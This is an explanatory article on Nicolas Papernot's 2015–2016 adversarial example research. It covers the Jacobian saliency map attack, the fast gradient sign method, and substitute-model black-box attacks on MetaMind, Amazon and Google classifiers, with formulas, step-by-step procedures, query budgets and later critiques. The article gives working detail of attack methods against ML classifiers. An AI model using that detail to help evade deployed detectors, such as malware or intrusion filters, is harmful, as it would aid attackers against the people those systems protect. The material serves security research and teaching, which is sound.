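# Nicolas Papernot's early adversarial attacks: the Jacobian saliency map attack and black-box transfer

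## What is an adversarial example, and what might an attacker know about the model?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a trained machine learning model misclassifies it while a person still reads it correctly. Early papers also call it an "adversarial sample". The input can be an email or a PDF file, but most of the research uses images. Between November 2015 and May 2016, Nicolas Papernot, then a doctoral student at Penn State, and several co-authors posted three papers on building such inputs. One describes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture (its layers and how they connect) and its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). The other two describe black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows neither and can at most submit inputs and see outputs.

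The white-box paper, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot et al., 2015), came first. It introduced what researchers now call the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few chosen pixels until a neural network assigns the image to a class the attacker picked. Papernot wrote the paper with Patrick McDaniel and Z. Berkay Celik of Penn State, Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin, Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon and Ananthram Swami of the US Army Research Laboratory. They posted it on 24 November 2015, and it appeared in 2016 at the first IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy.

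Ian Goodfellow of Google joined the team for the black-box work, and Fredrikson left. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), posted in February 2016, describes an attack on a classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that offered image classification online. In May 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow released a report on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. That report added attacks on services run by Amazon and Google. The February paper was not printed until 2 April 2017, when it appeared at the security conference ASIA CCS as *Practical black-box attacks against machine learning* (2017). The printed version includes the same Amazon and Google experiments, so it and the May report don't count as independent evidence.

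Papernot is an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a faculty member at the Vector Institute, according to the university's *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (September 2026).

### The smallest change that flips the label

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a probability for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Most of these experiments use MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Each input is 784 numbers, one for each pixel in a 28-by-28 image, ranging from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink). The output is ten probabilities, one per digit.

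Training relies on gradients. A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of the numbers it depends on changes. During training, the quantity is the model's error and the numbers are the model's parameters, and the training program nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the error. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed, calculate how the error depends on each pixel, and nudge the pixels to raise the error. This takes about as much computation as a single training step, so anyone who has the parameters can run these attacks with little computing power.

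The usual formal statement is a minimisation. Write $x$ for the original input and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to it:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{label}(x+\delta) \neq \text{label}(x)$$

If the attacker wants a particular wrong class $t$, the condition becomes $\text{label}(x+\delta) = t$. Papernot and colleagues point out that finding the smallest $\delta$ is a non-linear and non-convex problem for a deep network, so a search can get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Practical attacks therefore produce a perturbation that is small but not provably the smallest.

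The formula uses the size of $\delta$ in place of the requirement that a human still reads the digit correctly. Size is only a convenient proxy for that requirement, and the formula leaves open how to measure size.

### Three ways to measure a perturbation

A norm measures the size of a list of numbers as a single number. The three norms that matter most here are L0, L1 and L-infinity. L0 counts the values that change, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and L-infinity (or the max norm) is the size of the largest single change.

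A perturbation can be smaller than another in the number of pixels it changes but larger in the most it changes any one pixel. Suppose a made-up classifier for three-pixel images computes the score $4x_1 - 3x_2 + 2x_3$ and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, so that a positive score means class A and a negative one class B. The image (0.5, 0.7, 0.3) scores 0.5, which gives class A a probability of 62%. One attacker changes only the first pixel, from 0.5 to 0.35, which lowers the score to −0.1 and flips the label to B. Another attacker changes all three pixels by 0.1, to (0.4, 0.8, 0.2), and gets a score of −0.4, which is also B.

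| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel only | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All three pixels | 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The one-pixel change is smaller by the first two measures and larger by L-infinity. Real attacks also differ in which measure they keep low. JSMA keeps L0 low. In the 2015 experiments it changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784, but it could change each one by the full range from blank to ink. Papernot and colleagues call the share of changed pixels the distortion. The other well-known attack of the period changes nearly every pixel but keeps L-infinity low.

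### The fast gradient sign method

That other attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a year before JSMA. The whole of it fits on one line:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the model's error (its training cost) on input $x$ with correct label $y$, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces each derivative to its sign, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the same amount, $\varepsilon$ (the input variation), in the direction that raises the error.

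In the three-pixel example, the correct label is A, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of A's probability. Its gradient at (0.5, 0.7, 0.3) is about (−1.51, 1.13, −0.76). The signs are (−1, +1, −1), so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the method subtracts 0.1 from the first and third pixels and adds 0.1 to the second. This is the all-pixel perturbation in the table. The score falls by 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 2) = 0.9, and the probability of A falls from 62% to 40%.

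FGSM discards the sizes because of the choice of norm. If the only limit is that no pixel may move by more than $\varepsilon$, there is no reason to move any pixel by less. FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within this limit for a linear model like this one, but only approximates it for a deep network, because it treats the error as a linear function of the pixels around $x$.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, an FGSM step shifts its score by $\varepsilon m n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 3$, the score shifts by a negligible 0.09 for three pixels, but by about 23.5 for 784 pixels. Each pixel changes by 0.01 in both cases, but the larger image has more pixels shifting the score in the same direction.

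On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the full pixel range, Goodfellow and colleagues drove a simple softmax classifier (a linear model with one output per digit) to an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, a stronger neural network of the time, got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The change to each pixel is large, but they argued that people can still read the digits easily because MNIST pixels are close to binary, ink or no ink. For colour photographs, they showed an example in which an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, changed the model's answer. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software package of attacks, states that a larger $\varepsilon$ fools the model more often but is easier for a person to notice.

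The linear explanation led to a good method for finding adversarial examples, FGSM, but it is probably not the reason deep networks have them. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* still described this explanation as generally accepted, though its title names a rival. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested the assumption of linearity directly by computing where a network is linear along the line between two inputs. An original image and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

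### What others had shown before JSMA

Security researchers had been studying deliberate evasion for years, mostly of spam and malware filters. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, reposted in 2017), used gradient descent to get malicious PDF files past a detector. Their attack lowers the detector's "malicious" score step by step while keeping the file within a maximum distance of the original. They argued that a sensible attacker should use the full distance allowed to get a confident mistake, rather than look for the smallest change, because a defender can easily stop a file that only just crosses the boundary by moving the threshold a little.

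Biggio and colleagues also considered a limited-knowledge attacker, who knows which features the detector uses and what type of classifier it is, but has neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker gathers similar files, trains a surrogate classifier on them, and attacks the surrogate. If the real detector gives feedback, Biggio and colleagues recommend training the surrogate on the detector's own labels. This approach contains most of the idea behind the 2016 black-box attack. Papernot's team added a way to do without the large collection of similar data, and tested the attack on deep networks whose design they did not know.

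Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They attacked image classifiers by approximately solving the minimisation above, measuring the perturbation's size by Euclidean distance and keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Their perturbations brought accuracy to zero, while random noise roughly sixteen times as strong left digits hardly readable to a person but still correctly classified about half the time.

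Szegedy and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that adversarial examples made for one network can transfer to others. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks on each, and fed examples made for one network to the others. With minimal perturbations, a network of the same design trained on the other half misclassified 5.9% of the examples, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. When they increased the strength of the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the figure rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that strength. Minimal perturbations only just cross one model's decision boundary, so a model with a slightly different boundary often classifies them correctly, and an attacker who needs transfer has to accept a more visible change.

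### Four goals and five levels of knowledge

By late 2015, researchers had described several attacks that made quite different assumptions about the attacker. Papernot and colleagues tried to put them on one chart, with the attacker's goal on one axis and the attacker's knowledge on the other. Together these make up a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The chart covers only attacks on a finished model, not tampering with its training.

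The attacker's goals run from easy to hard. In confidence reduction, the attacker only wants to make the model less confident. In misclassification, any wrong label will do. In targeted misclassification, the attacker has to produce an input that gets a chosen label, but the input need not look like anything. For example, Nguyen and colleagues made patterns of noise that a network confidently labelled as a television. The hardest goal is source/target misclassification, where the attacker starts from a particular input, such as an image of a 3, and has to make the model label it as a chosen class, such as 8.

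The levels of knowledge are these, from most to least:

| Level | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | Everything, including the training data, the training method and the finished parameters |
| Architecture | The network's layers, weights and biases, but not the training data |
| Training data | A dataset drawn from the same source as the original, but no knowledge of the network |
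| Oracle | The ability to submit chosen inputs and see how the model classifies them |
| Samples | A fixed collection of inputs and outputs, with no way to choose the inputs |

"Architecture" is a slightly misleading name, because this level includes the parameters and corresponds to what people now call white-box access. The two lowest levels come from cryptography, which has long distinguished a codebreaker who can have chosen messages encrypted from one who only intercepts some messages along with their encrypted forms. Papernot and colleagues rightly call the ordering loose, since an attacker with a good dataset and no access to the model is not clearly stronger than one with unlimited queries and no data. The limited-knowledge attacker described by Biggio and colleagues doesn't fit any single level, because they have data similar to the training data, know the type of classifier and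 may be able to query it.

JSMA requires architecture-level knowledge of the model and aims for source/target misclassification. It needs the model's parameters to compute the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that describe how each output changes with each pixel.

In the black-box paper, the attacker has a strict form of oracle access, seeing only the winning label for each input and not the probabilities behind it. Papernot and colleagues chose this limit because real services more often expose labels, and because labels reveal much less about the model. The attacker trains a substitute, a local stand-in for the target, and builds the adversarial examples on that. The attacks on Amazon and Google in the May 2016 report use the same level of access. The goal in these black-box attacks is also easier than JSMA's, since any wrong label counts as a success. Comparing their success rates with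 JSMA's therefore doesn't show how much an attacker loses without access to the parameters.

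## How does the saliency map attack choose which pixels to change?

JSMA calculates how each pixel affects each output of the network, changes the two pixels that most move the network toward the attacker's chosen class, and repeats until the network predicts that class. Papernot and colleagues first tried the idea on a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output. They trained it to compute the logical AND, so the output should be 1 only when both inputs round to 1.

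If the first input stays at 1 and the second rises from 0.37 to 0.43, the output jumps from 0.11 to 0.95. The right answer is still 0, because both values of the second input round to 0. The average slope over that step is about 14, while most of the output surface is nearly flat. An attacker who can compute the slope therefore knows where a small change will work. The slope is a poor guide to the effect of large changes, though. When the second input is 0, the slope is close to zero, yet raising that input to 1 switches the output from 0 to 1. This matters for JSMA because its standard version moves each chosen pixel all the way to full ink.

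### From the Jacobian to a score

For a digit classifier, the slopes make up the Jacobian (the "forward derivative" in the original paper), which has 784 × 10 entries:

$$J_{ij}(x) = \frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $F_j$ is the network's output for class $j$ and $x_i$ is pixel $i$. Papernot and colleagues compute it layer by layer, starting from the input and using the chain rule to get each layer's derivatives from those of the layer before. This works for any network without loops whose neurons have differentiable activation functions.

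They called the approach much more powerful than gradient descent on the training error, which is what FGSM and similar attacks use. But the two are closely related. As Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, point out, the gradient of the error is itself built from entries of the Jacobian. JSMA's real novelty is the way it combines those entries, which Papernot and colleagues call an adversarial saliency map. For a target class $t$, they give each pixel the score

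$$S(x,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \left| \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first condition rules out pixels where more ink would lower the target's output. The second rules out pixels where more ink would raise the other nine outputs overall, because the target's output might then rise without becoming the highest. The attacker ranks the remaining pixels by the product. To find pixels to remove ink from instead, the attacker reverses both conditions.

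### Why the attack picks pixels in pairs

Very few single pixels pass both tests. Papernot and colleagues therefore score pairs, adding the two pixels' derivatives together before applying the conditions. Their own example shows why this helps:

| | Effect on the target | Combined effect on other classes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

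A pixel that slightly raises the other classes' scores is rejected on its own, as is one that slightly lowers the target class's score. The two can be chosen as a pair if each makes up for the other's flaw. Groups of three or more would be even more flexible, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size.

At each step, the algorithm sets the best pair of pixels to full intensity, removes both from the search and recomputes the Jacobian for the altered image. It never undoes a change, and it stops when the network outputs the target class, when no pixels remain to search, or when it reaches a preset limit on distortion.

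### Why the derivatives come before the softmax

The final step of a digit classifier, the softmax, turns ten raw scores (the logits) into probabilities that add up to 1. On a typical digit, Papernot and colleagues' network gives one class a probability of 0.99 and most of the others less than a millionth. They argue that the softmax produces such extreme derivatives that the saliency map loses accuracy, so they take derivatives of the logits instead.

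Another reason to use logits is that the formula's two conditions are equivalent when applied to probabilities. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the target gains, the other classes lose, and the score is just the square of the target's derivative. Logits can all rise together, so the second condition can rule out pixels that meet the first.

Using logits also has a drawback. Carlini and Wagner (2016) noted in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the map treats changes in all logits as equally important. The attack can reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 because the pixel also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even if that class would still have almost no probability.

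Experiments don't clearly favour probabilities or logits. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, tested both on an MNIST network trained to copy another network's probabilities. Counting only the easiest target for each image, the attack changed 17.9 pixels on average with probabilities and 52.0 with logits. Carlini and Wagner found the opposite on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the attack changed 58 values on average with logits and 110 with probabilities.

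### 270,000 attempts on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues first took one image of each digit and, with no limit on distortion, turned every digit into every other. When they started from a blank image instead, the attack drew recognisable digits for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, which suggests that the saliency map finds at least some of the pixels that people also use to recognise digits.

In the main experiment, Papernot and colleagues tried to make each of 30,000 images pass for each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. They capped distortion at 14.5% of the pixels, which allows 56 steps of two pixels each, or 112 pixels. The attack reached its target in 97.10% of attempts, each in less than a second. The average distortion was 4.02% for successful attempts and 4.44% for all attempts. Darkening pixels worked in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. They attribute this to the information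 lost when ink is removed, but MNIST images are also mostly blank, so there is less to darken.

The 97% figure depends on the network. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020), Combey, Loison and colleagues got 96.7% on a network with accuracy close to the original's. With the same cap, success fell to 87.3% on a slightly more accurate network, and the average number of changed pixels rose to 44.6. The number of changed pixels also depends on the kind of image. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a version of JSMA changed an average of 34.8 pixels on MNIST but 93.1 on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images of the same size.

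### Measuring which digits resist

Some digits are harder to produce than others. The most difficult targets were 1 and 7, and the easiest were 0, 8 and 9, which makes sense for an attack that can only add ink. Papernot and colleagues summarised this in a hardness measure for each source digit $s$ and target $t$:

$$H(s,t) = \int \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\, d\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the success rate and $\varepsilon(s,t,\tau)$ is the average distortion at that rate, measured as a share of pixels (unlike FGSM's $\varepsilon$, which is a step size). A pair of digits is hard if the attack has to change many pixels to succeed often. They estimated $H$ by running the attack at nine distortion limits, from 0.3% to 38.3%, with 9,000 attempts at each.

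A defender would rather know the hardness without running thousands of attacks. For this they proposed the adversarial distance:

$$A(x,t) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of pixels with } S(x,t)[i] > 0}{\text{total number of pixels}}$$

The adversarial distance is the share of pixels that score zero in the first saliency map, although in practice Papernot and his coauthors counted pairs of pixels. A value near 1 means that the attacker has few useful moves. Averaged over 1,000 images, the distances varied across digit pairs in a similar way to the measured hardness.

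Papernot and colleagues also suggested using the smallest distance over a dataset as a measure of the network's robustness. This is a weak basis for a security claim because the distance counts useful pixels but ignores how useful each one is. A network for which this map finds few useful pixels could also still be easy to fool by another method.

### Readable is not the same as invisible

To check whether people could still read the altered digits, Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants were asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. They correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of those with distortion below 14.29%, and 71% of those with more distortion. The 14.29% threshold equals 112 of an image's 784 pixels, the most the attack could change in the main experiment.

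The altered digits usually remain readable. Papernot and colleagues also concluded that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but they never asked people whether an image looked altered. A typical successful attack sets about 32 pixels to full ink, often where the background was blank. Papernot and colleagues found that the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the altered images than in the originals. Checking this sum would catch the attack on MNIST, though they doubted that it would work everywhere.

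People can read the digits more easily when each pixel changes less. When pixels moved by at most 0.7 in either direction, participants did about as well as on unaltered digits. But smaller steps require the attacker to change more pixels, so Papernot and colleagues used the full step.

### The cost of searching every pair

JSMA scores every pair of pixels at each step, and an MNIST image has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, which make about 11.3 billion pairs, roughly 37,000 times as many. Papernot and colleagues wrote that they had no reason to expect worse performance on larger architectures, but they tested only MNIST.

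Carlini and Wagner tried to use JSMA on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, they estimated that each step of the pair search would take about 2<sup>36</sup> operations, or 69 billion. Without the search, success dropped dramatically. They therefore recorded JSMA's success rate on ImageNet as 0%. This figure reflects the computation the search requires, so it isn't evidence that large networks resist sparse changes. Their own L0 attack reached a randomly chosen target class on every image, changing 410 pixels on average.

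Scoring every pair is also unnecessary. A pair's score increases if either pixel raises the target class's output more or lowers the other classes' combined output more. A program could therefore discard any pixel that is worse in both respects than at least two others and still find an equally good pair. The time saved would depend on how many pixels remain.

Carlini and Wagner could compare the attacks directly on smaller images. They set no limit on distortion and picked a wrong class at random as each target. Every attack in this comparison succeeded every time. The table gives the average number of changed values.

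| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 16 | 13 |
| JSMA with logits | 56 | 58 |
| JSMA with probabilities | 45 | 110 |

JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds two at a time. Carlini and Wagner instead start by finding an adversarial example that may change every pixel. They then restore the pixel that contributes least and search again with the remaining ones, repeating this until the search fails. Because each round readjusts the remaining pixels, a bad early choice does less harm than it does in JSMA. Their attack took 2 to 10 times as long as a version of JSMA that they had made 50 times faster. They described their altered MNIST digits as "visually noticeable", even though so few pixels had changed.

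### Repairs to the saliency map

Wiyatno and Xu's Maximal JSMA doesn't require the attacker to choose in advance a target class or whether to increase or decrease pixel values. At each step it considers every class and both directions, changes the best pair of pixels, and stops once the network gives any wrong label. On the MNIST network trained to copy another's probabilities, it changed 14.1 pixels on average, against 17.9 for ordinary JSMA aimed at the easiest target. On CIFAR-10 it changed more, 19.1 against 15.5.

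Combey and colleagues addressed the problem with the logits. Suppose the network gives the current class a probability of 0.5, the target 0.49, a third class 0.01 and the rest zero. JSMA still gives weight to lowering the classes at zero, even though their probabilities can't fall any further. Weighted JSMA multiplies each rival class's derivative by that class's current probability, so the search concentrates on the class the target must overtake. Taylor JSMA also multiplies by how much each pixel can still increase before reaching its maximum. On the more accurate MNIST network, these changes raised success from 87.3% to 97.0% and 98.7% respectively, and Taylor JSMA changed 35.5 pixels on average instead of 44.6.

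The stronger variants also make the original retraining test look less reassuring. Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 adversarial examples to the training set and attacked the retrained network. The success rate fell by 7.2% and average distortion rose by 37.5%, which they took as a preliminary sign that such training helps. Combey and colleagues ran a similar test with 20,000 JSMA examples. Ordinary JSMA's success rate fell to 77.9%, but Taylor JSMA still succeeded 85.1% of the time.

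Sheatsley and colleagues, who include McDaniel from the original team, built 576 attacks by combining the saliency map and its alternatives with different error functions, optimisers and norms. Their version of the map differs slightly from the original because it doesn't use the target class. On MNIST, JSMA ranked about 30th of 192 L0 attacks by the budget needed to push accuracy below 1%, with a normalised budget of 0.17 compared with 0.10 for the best attack. They attributed this to the saliency map, since using no map, or one derived from DeepFool (an attack that steps towards the nearest decision boundary), was almost always better. But when they compared L0 attacks on MNIST across all budgets, JSMA's map tended to beat DeepFool's.

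### Malware and network traffic

Papernot and colleagues expected an attack that changes few features to be especially useful for malware, which an attacker can't alter as freely as an image. Combey and colleagues report that JSMA spread to intrusion detection and other security work, which they attribute to its speed and simplicity. The computation needed for the pair search hardly matters in this work. For example, one of the network-traffic datasets that Sheatsley and colleagues used has 41 features, which make only 820 pairs.

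Turning the altered features back into a real file or connection is difficult. Sheatsley and colleagues tested attacks on features from network traffic, phishing pages and malware, but did not require the results to correspond to valid traffic or working programs. Success in such a test shows that the classifier is fragile, but an attacker would still have to build a file or connection that has those features and works as intended.

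### What replaced it

JSMA has largely dropped out of current tests of sparse attacks, which limit the number of changed pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) omits it from a comparison that includes newer methods such as Sparse-RS, a random search, and sparse-AutoAttack, which combines Sparse-RS with two gradient-based attacks. *USAD* (2026), which proposes a way to detect adversarial examples, also uses a newer attack, Sparse-PGD, for its L0 test.

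*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) mentions JSMA only as an early greedy method, but its measurements help explain why such methods perform poorly. The paper compares the effect that the gradient predicts for a full change to one pixel with the actual effect. On ImageNet models, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.21 to 0.04, so the predicted size was almost useless. On two of the models, changing the 0.1% of pixels with the best predictions moved the image slightly away from misclassification on average. The AND network has the same problem on a small scale, since the slope at one point can't describe the effect of a jump across the whole range.

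JSMA changes the top-ranked pair of pixels at every step and keeps the change whether or not it helped. The 2026 paper's attack also uses the gradient to suggest pixels, but it keeps a change only if the network's output moves in the right direction. Removing that check made the attack fail on 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more of the images. With the check in place, changing at most 50 of an image's 50,176 pixels left a standard ImageNet network correct on only 3.3% of the test images. Any wrong label counted as a success.

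## How did the team fool commercial models it could only query?

An attacker who sees only labels can't compute the gradients of the target model (the oracle). Papernot and colleagues used the gradients of a local substitute instead, and the oracle misclassified most of the resulting adversarial examples.

### Training the substitute

Against a digit classifier, the attack runs as follows:

1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit.
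2. Send the images to the oracle and record its labels.
3. Choose a network design that suits the task and train it on those labels.
4. For each image in the set, make a new one a small step away, in a direction taken from the substitute's Jacobian.
5. Have the oracle label the new images, add them to the set, retrain the substitute and go back to step 4.
6. After a few rounds, run FGSM on the substitute and send the results to the oracle.

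Papernot and colleagues call step 4 Jacobian-based dataset augmentation:

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda \cdot \text{sign}(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here $S_\rho$ is the set after $\rho$ rounds, $F$ is the substitute and $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the oracle's label for $x$. The term $J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]$ is the part of the Jacobian that describes how the substitute's output for that label changes with each pixel. The step size $\lambda$ was usually 0.1.

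Suppose the substitute is the three-pixel classifier from earlier and the oracle labels the image (0.5, 0.7, 0.3) as A. A step of 0.1 gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.4), which the substitute labels A with more confidence. A step of −0.1 gives (0.4, 0.8, 0.2), which the substitute labels B. If the oracle still labels that second image A, the substitute's decision boundary is in the wrong place, and retraining will tend to move it.

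With a positive $\lambda$, the formula as written gives the first kind of step. But *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes the augmentation as identical to FGSM, which takes the second kind. The sign matters less in the later version of the attack, which alternates between the two.

The attacker needs the seeds because random queries don't work. When Papernot and colleagues queried the oracle with Gaussian noise, the substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the oracle was built for. The attacker also can't query every possible image, since there are about 10<sup>1888</sup> 28-by-28 images with 256 shades of grey.

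### An inaccurate copy is good enough

FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative. The substitute's derivatives therefore have to match the oracle's in sign for most of the important pixels, which is possible even if the substitute gets many labels wrong. In a test on traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy fooled the oracle about as often as, or more often than, those from two substitutes with 71.42% accuracy.

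The substitute's design matters more than its accuracy. Success rates in Papernot and colleagues' tests varied considerably with the design, though they described its effect as limited. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ on MNIST, adversarial examples made with a substitute of the same design as the oracle fooled the oracle 75.74% of the time. The rate was 61% to 66% for other substitutes with convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and 43% to 54% for substitutes without them. Juuti and colleagues later paired five target designs with five substitute designs, and 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs did worse than the matched pair for the same target.

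### Counting the queries

Each round doubles the set, so $n$ seeds become $n \cdot 2^\rho$ images after $\rho$ rounds, and the oracle must label each image once. A hundred seeds therefore require 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, slowed this growth with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The set doubles for the first $\sigma$ rounds, and after that the attacker extends only $\kappa$ randomly chosen images per round. The total is

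$$n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$$

With 100 seeds, $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, six rounds cost 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

They also made the step alternate. After several steps in the same direction, pixel values run past 0 or 1 and the program has to clip them, so new images add little. Multiplying the step by −1 every $\tau$ rounds avoids this:

$$\lambda_\rho = \lambda \cdot (-1)^{\lfloor \rho/\tau \rfloor}$$

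With $\tau = 3$, a substitute network agreed with a target network on 89.28% of the MNIST test images after nine rounds, compared with 78.01% with a fixed step. Adding reservoir sampling lowered agreement to 82.90%, which was still better than the original method and took far fewer queries. Neither change helped against a decision tree, and using both lowered agreement from 62.75% to 48.62%.

### MetaMind, Amazon and Google

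For the MetaMind test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images, and the service trained a deep network on them in 36 hours. The team couldn't see or choose the network's design. MetaMind reported an accuracy of 94.97% on images it had held back.

The team trained one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits that they drew themselves on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the substitutes were 81.20% and 67.00% accurate. The team then applied FGSM to all 10,000 MNIST test images. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the examples from the first substitute and 78.72% of those from the second. The second result is more impressive because that substitute was trained without any MNIST images. The paper reports 6,400 queries, which is right for 100 starting images. By the same arithmetic, the 150 starting images behind the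 84.24% figure needed 9,600.

Amazon and Google also trained classifiers automatically on uploaded MNIST data. Amazon's reached 92.17% accuracy and Google's about 92%. The team started from 100 MNIST test images and tried two kinds of substitute, a deep network and logistic regression (a simple linear classifier). Amazon's service returned probabilities as well as labels, but the team used only the labels. The table gives the share of examples that each service misclassified at $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

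| Rounds and queries | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds, 800 queries | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6 rounds, 6,400 queries | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 6 rounds with both refinements, 2,000 queries | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The misclassification rates usually quoted, 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, come from the logistic substitute after 800 queries. Amazon's documentation showed that its model was also a logistic regression, which helps explain why the simple substitute did so well. Google hadn't disclosed what kind of model it used. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, 800 queries cost 8 cents.

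The team also attacked a traffic-sign model that they had trained on their own machine with 35,000 colour images in 43 classes. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the model misclassified 64.24% to 69.03% of the adversarial examples, depending on the substitute. The team started from 500 or 1,000 seeds and ran six rounds, which by the doubling rule means 32,000 or 64,000 queries. The attacker needs few images to start, but the number of queries can approach or exceed the size of the victim's training set.

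Papernot and colleagues told MetaMind, Amazon and Google about the attacks. They attacked only models in their own accounts, so no customer was affected.

### Easy targets and a large perturbation

The attacks were blind in that the companies chose the training methods, but the team supplied the data, and MNIST is easy for an attacker to imitate. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, point out that the Google service in these tests was the Prediction API, which trains a model on the user's own data. The Cloud Vision API is a separate, ready-made image classifier that Google trained on large amounts of its own data. The 88.94% figure therefore does not measure how easily an attacker could fool Google's own image recognition.

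The perturbation is also large. These attacks used $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey. *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2017) tested much cruder methods at that size on four MNIST networks. One method shifted each image along the difference between the average images of two classes, which requires some labelled images but no substitute model or queries. It fooled the networks on 20.2% to 97.1% of images, while random noise fooled them on 4.1% to 38.5%. The 97.1% was for the one network without convolutional layers. Amazon's logistic regression has none either, so this method might have worked nearly as well on it as the substitute-based attack.

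The success rates count every misclassified example, including those made from images that the model already got wrong, but this makes little difference. Amazon's model misclassified about 8% of the original test images. Even if it also misclassified every altered version of those images, the attack still fooled it on at least 95.9% of the images it had classified correctly.

### Attacks that need no substitute

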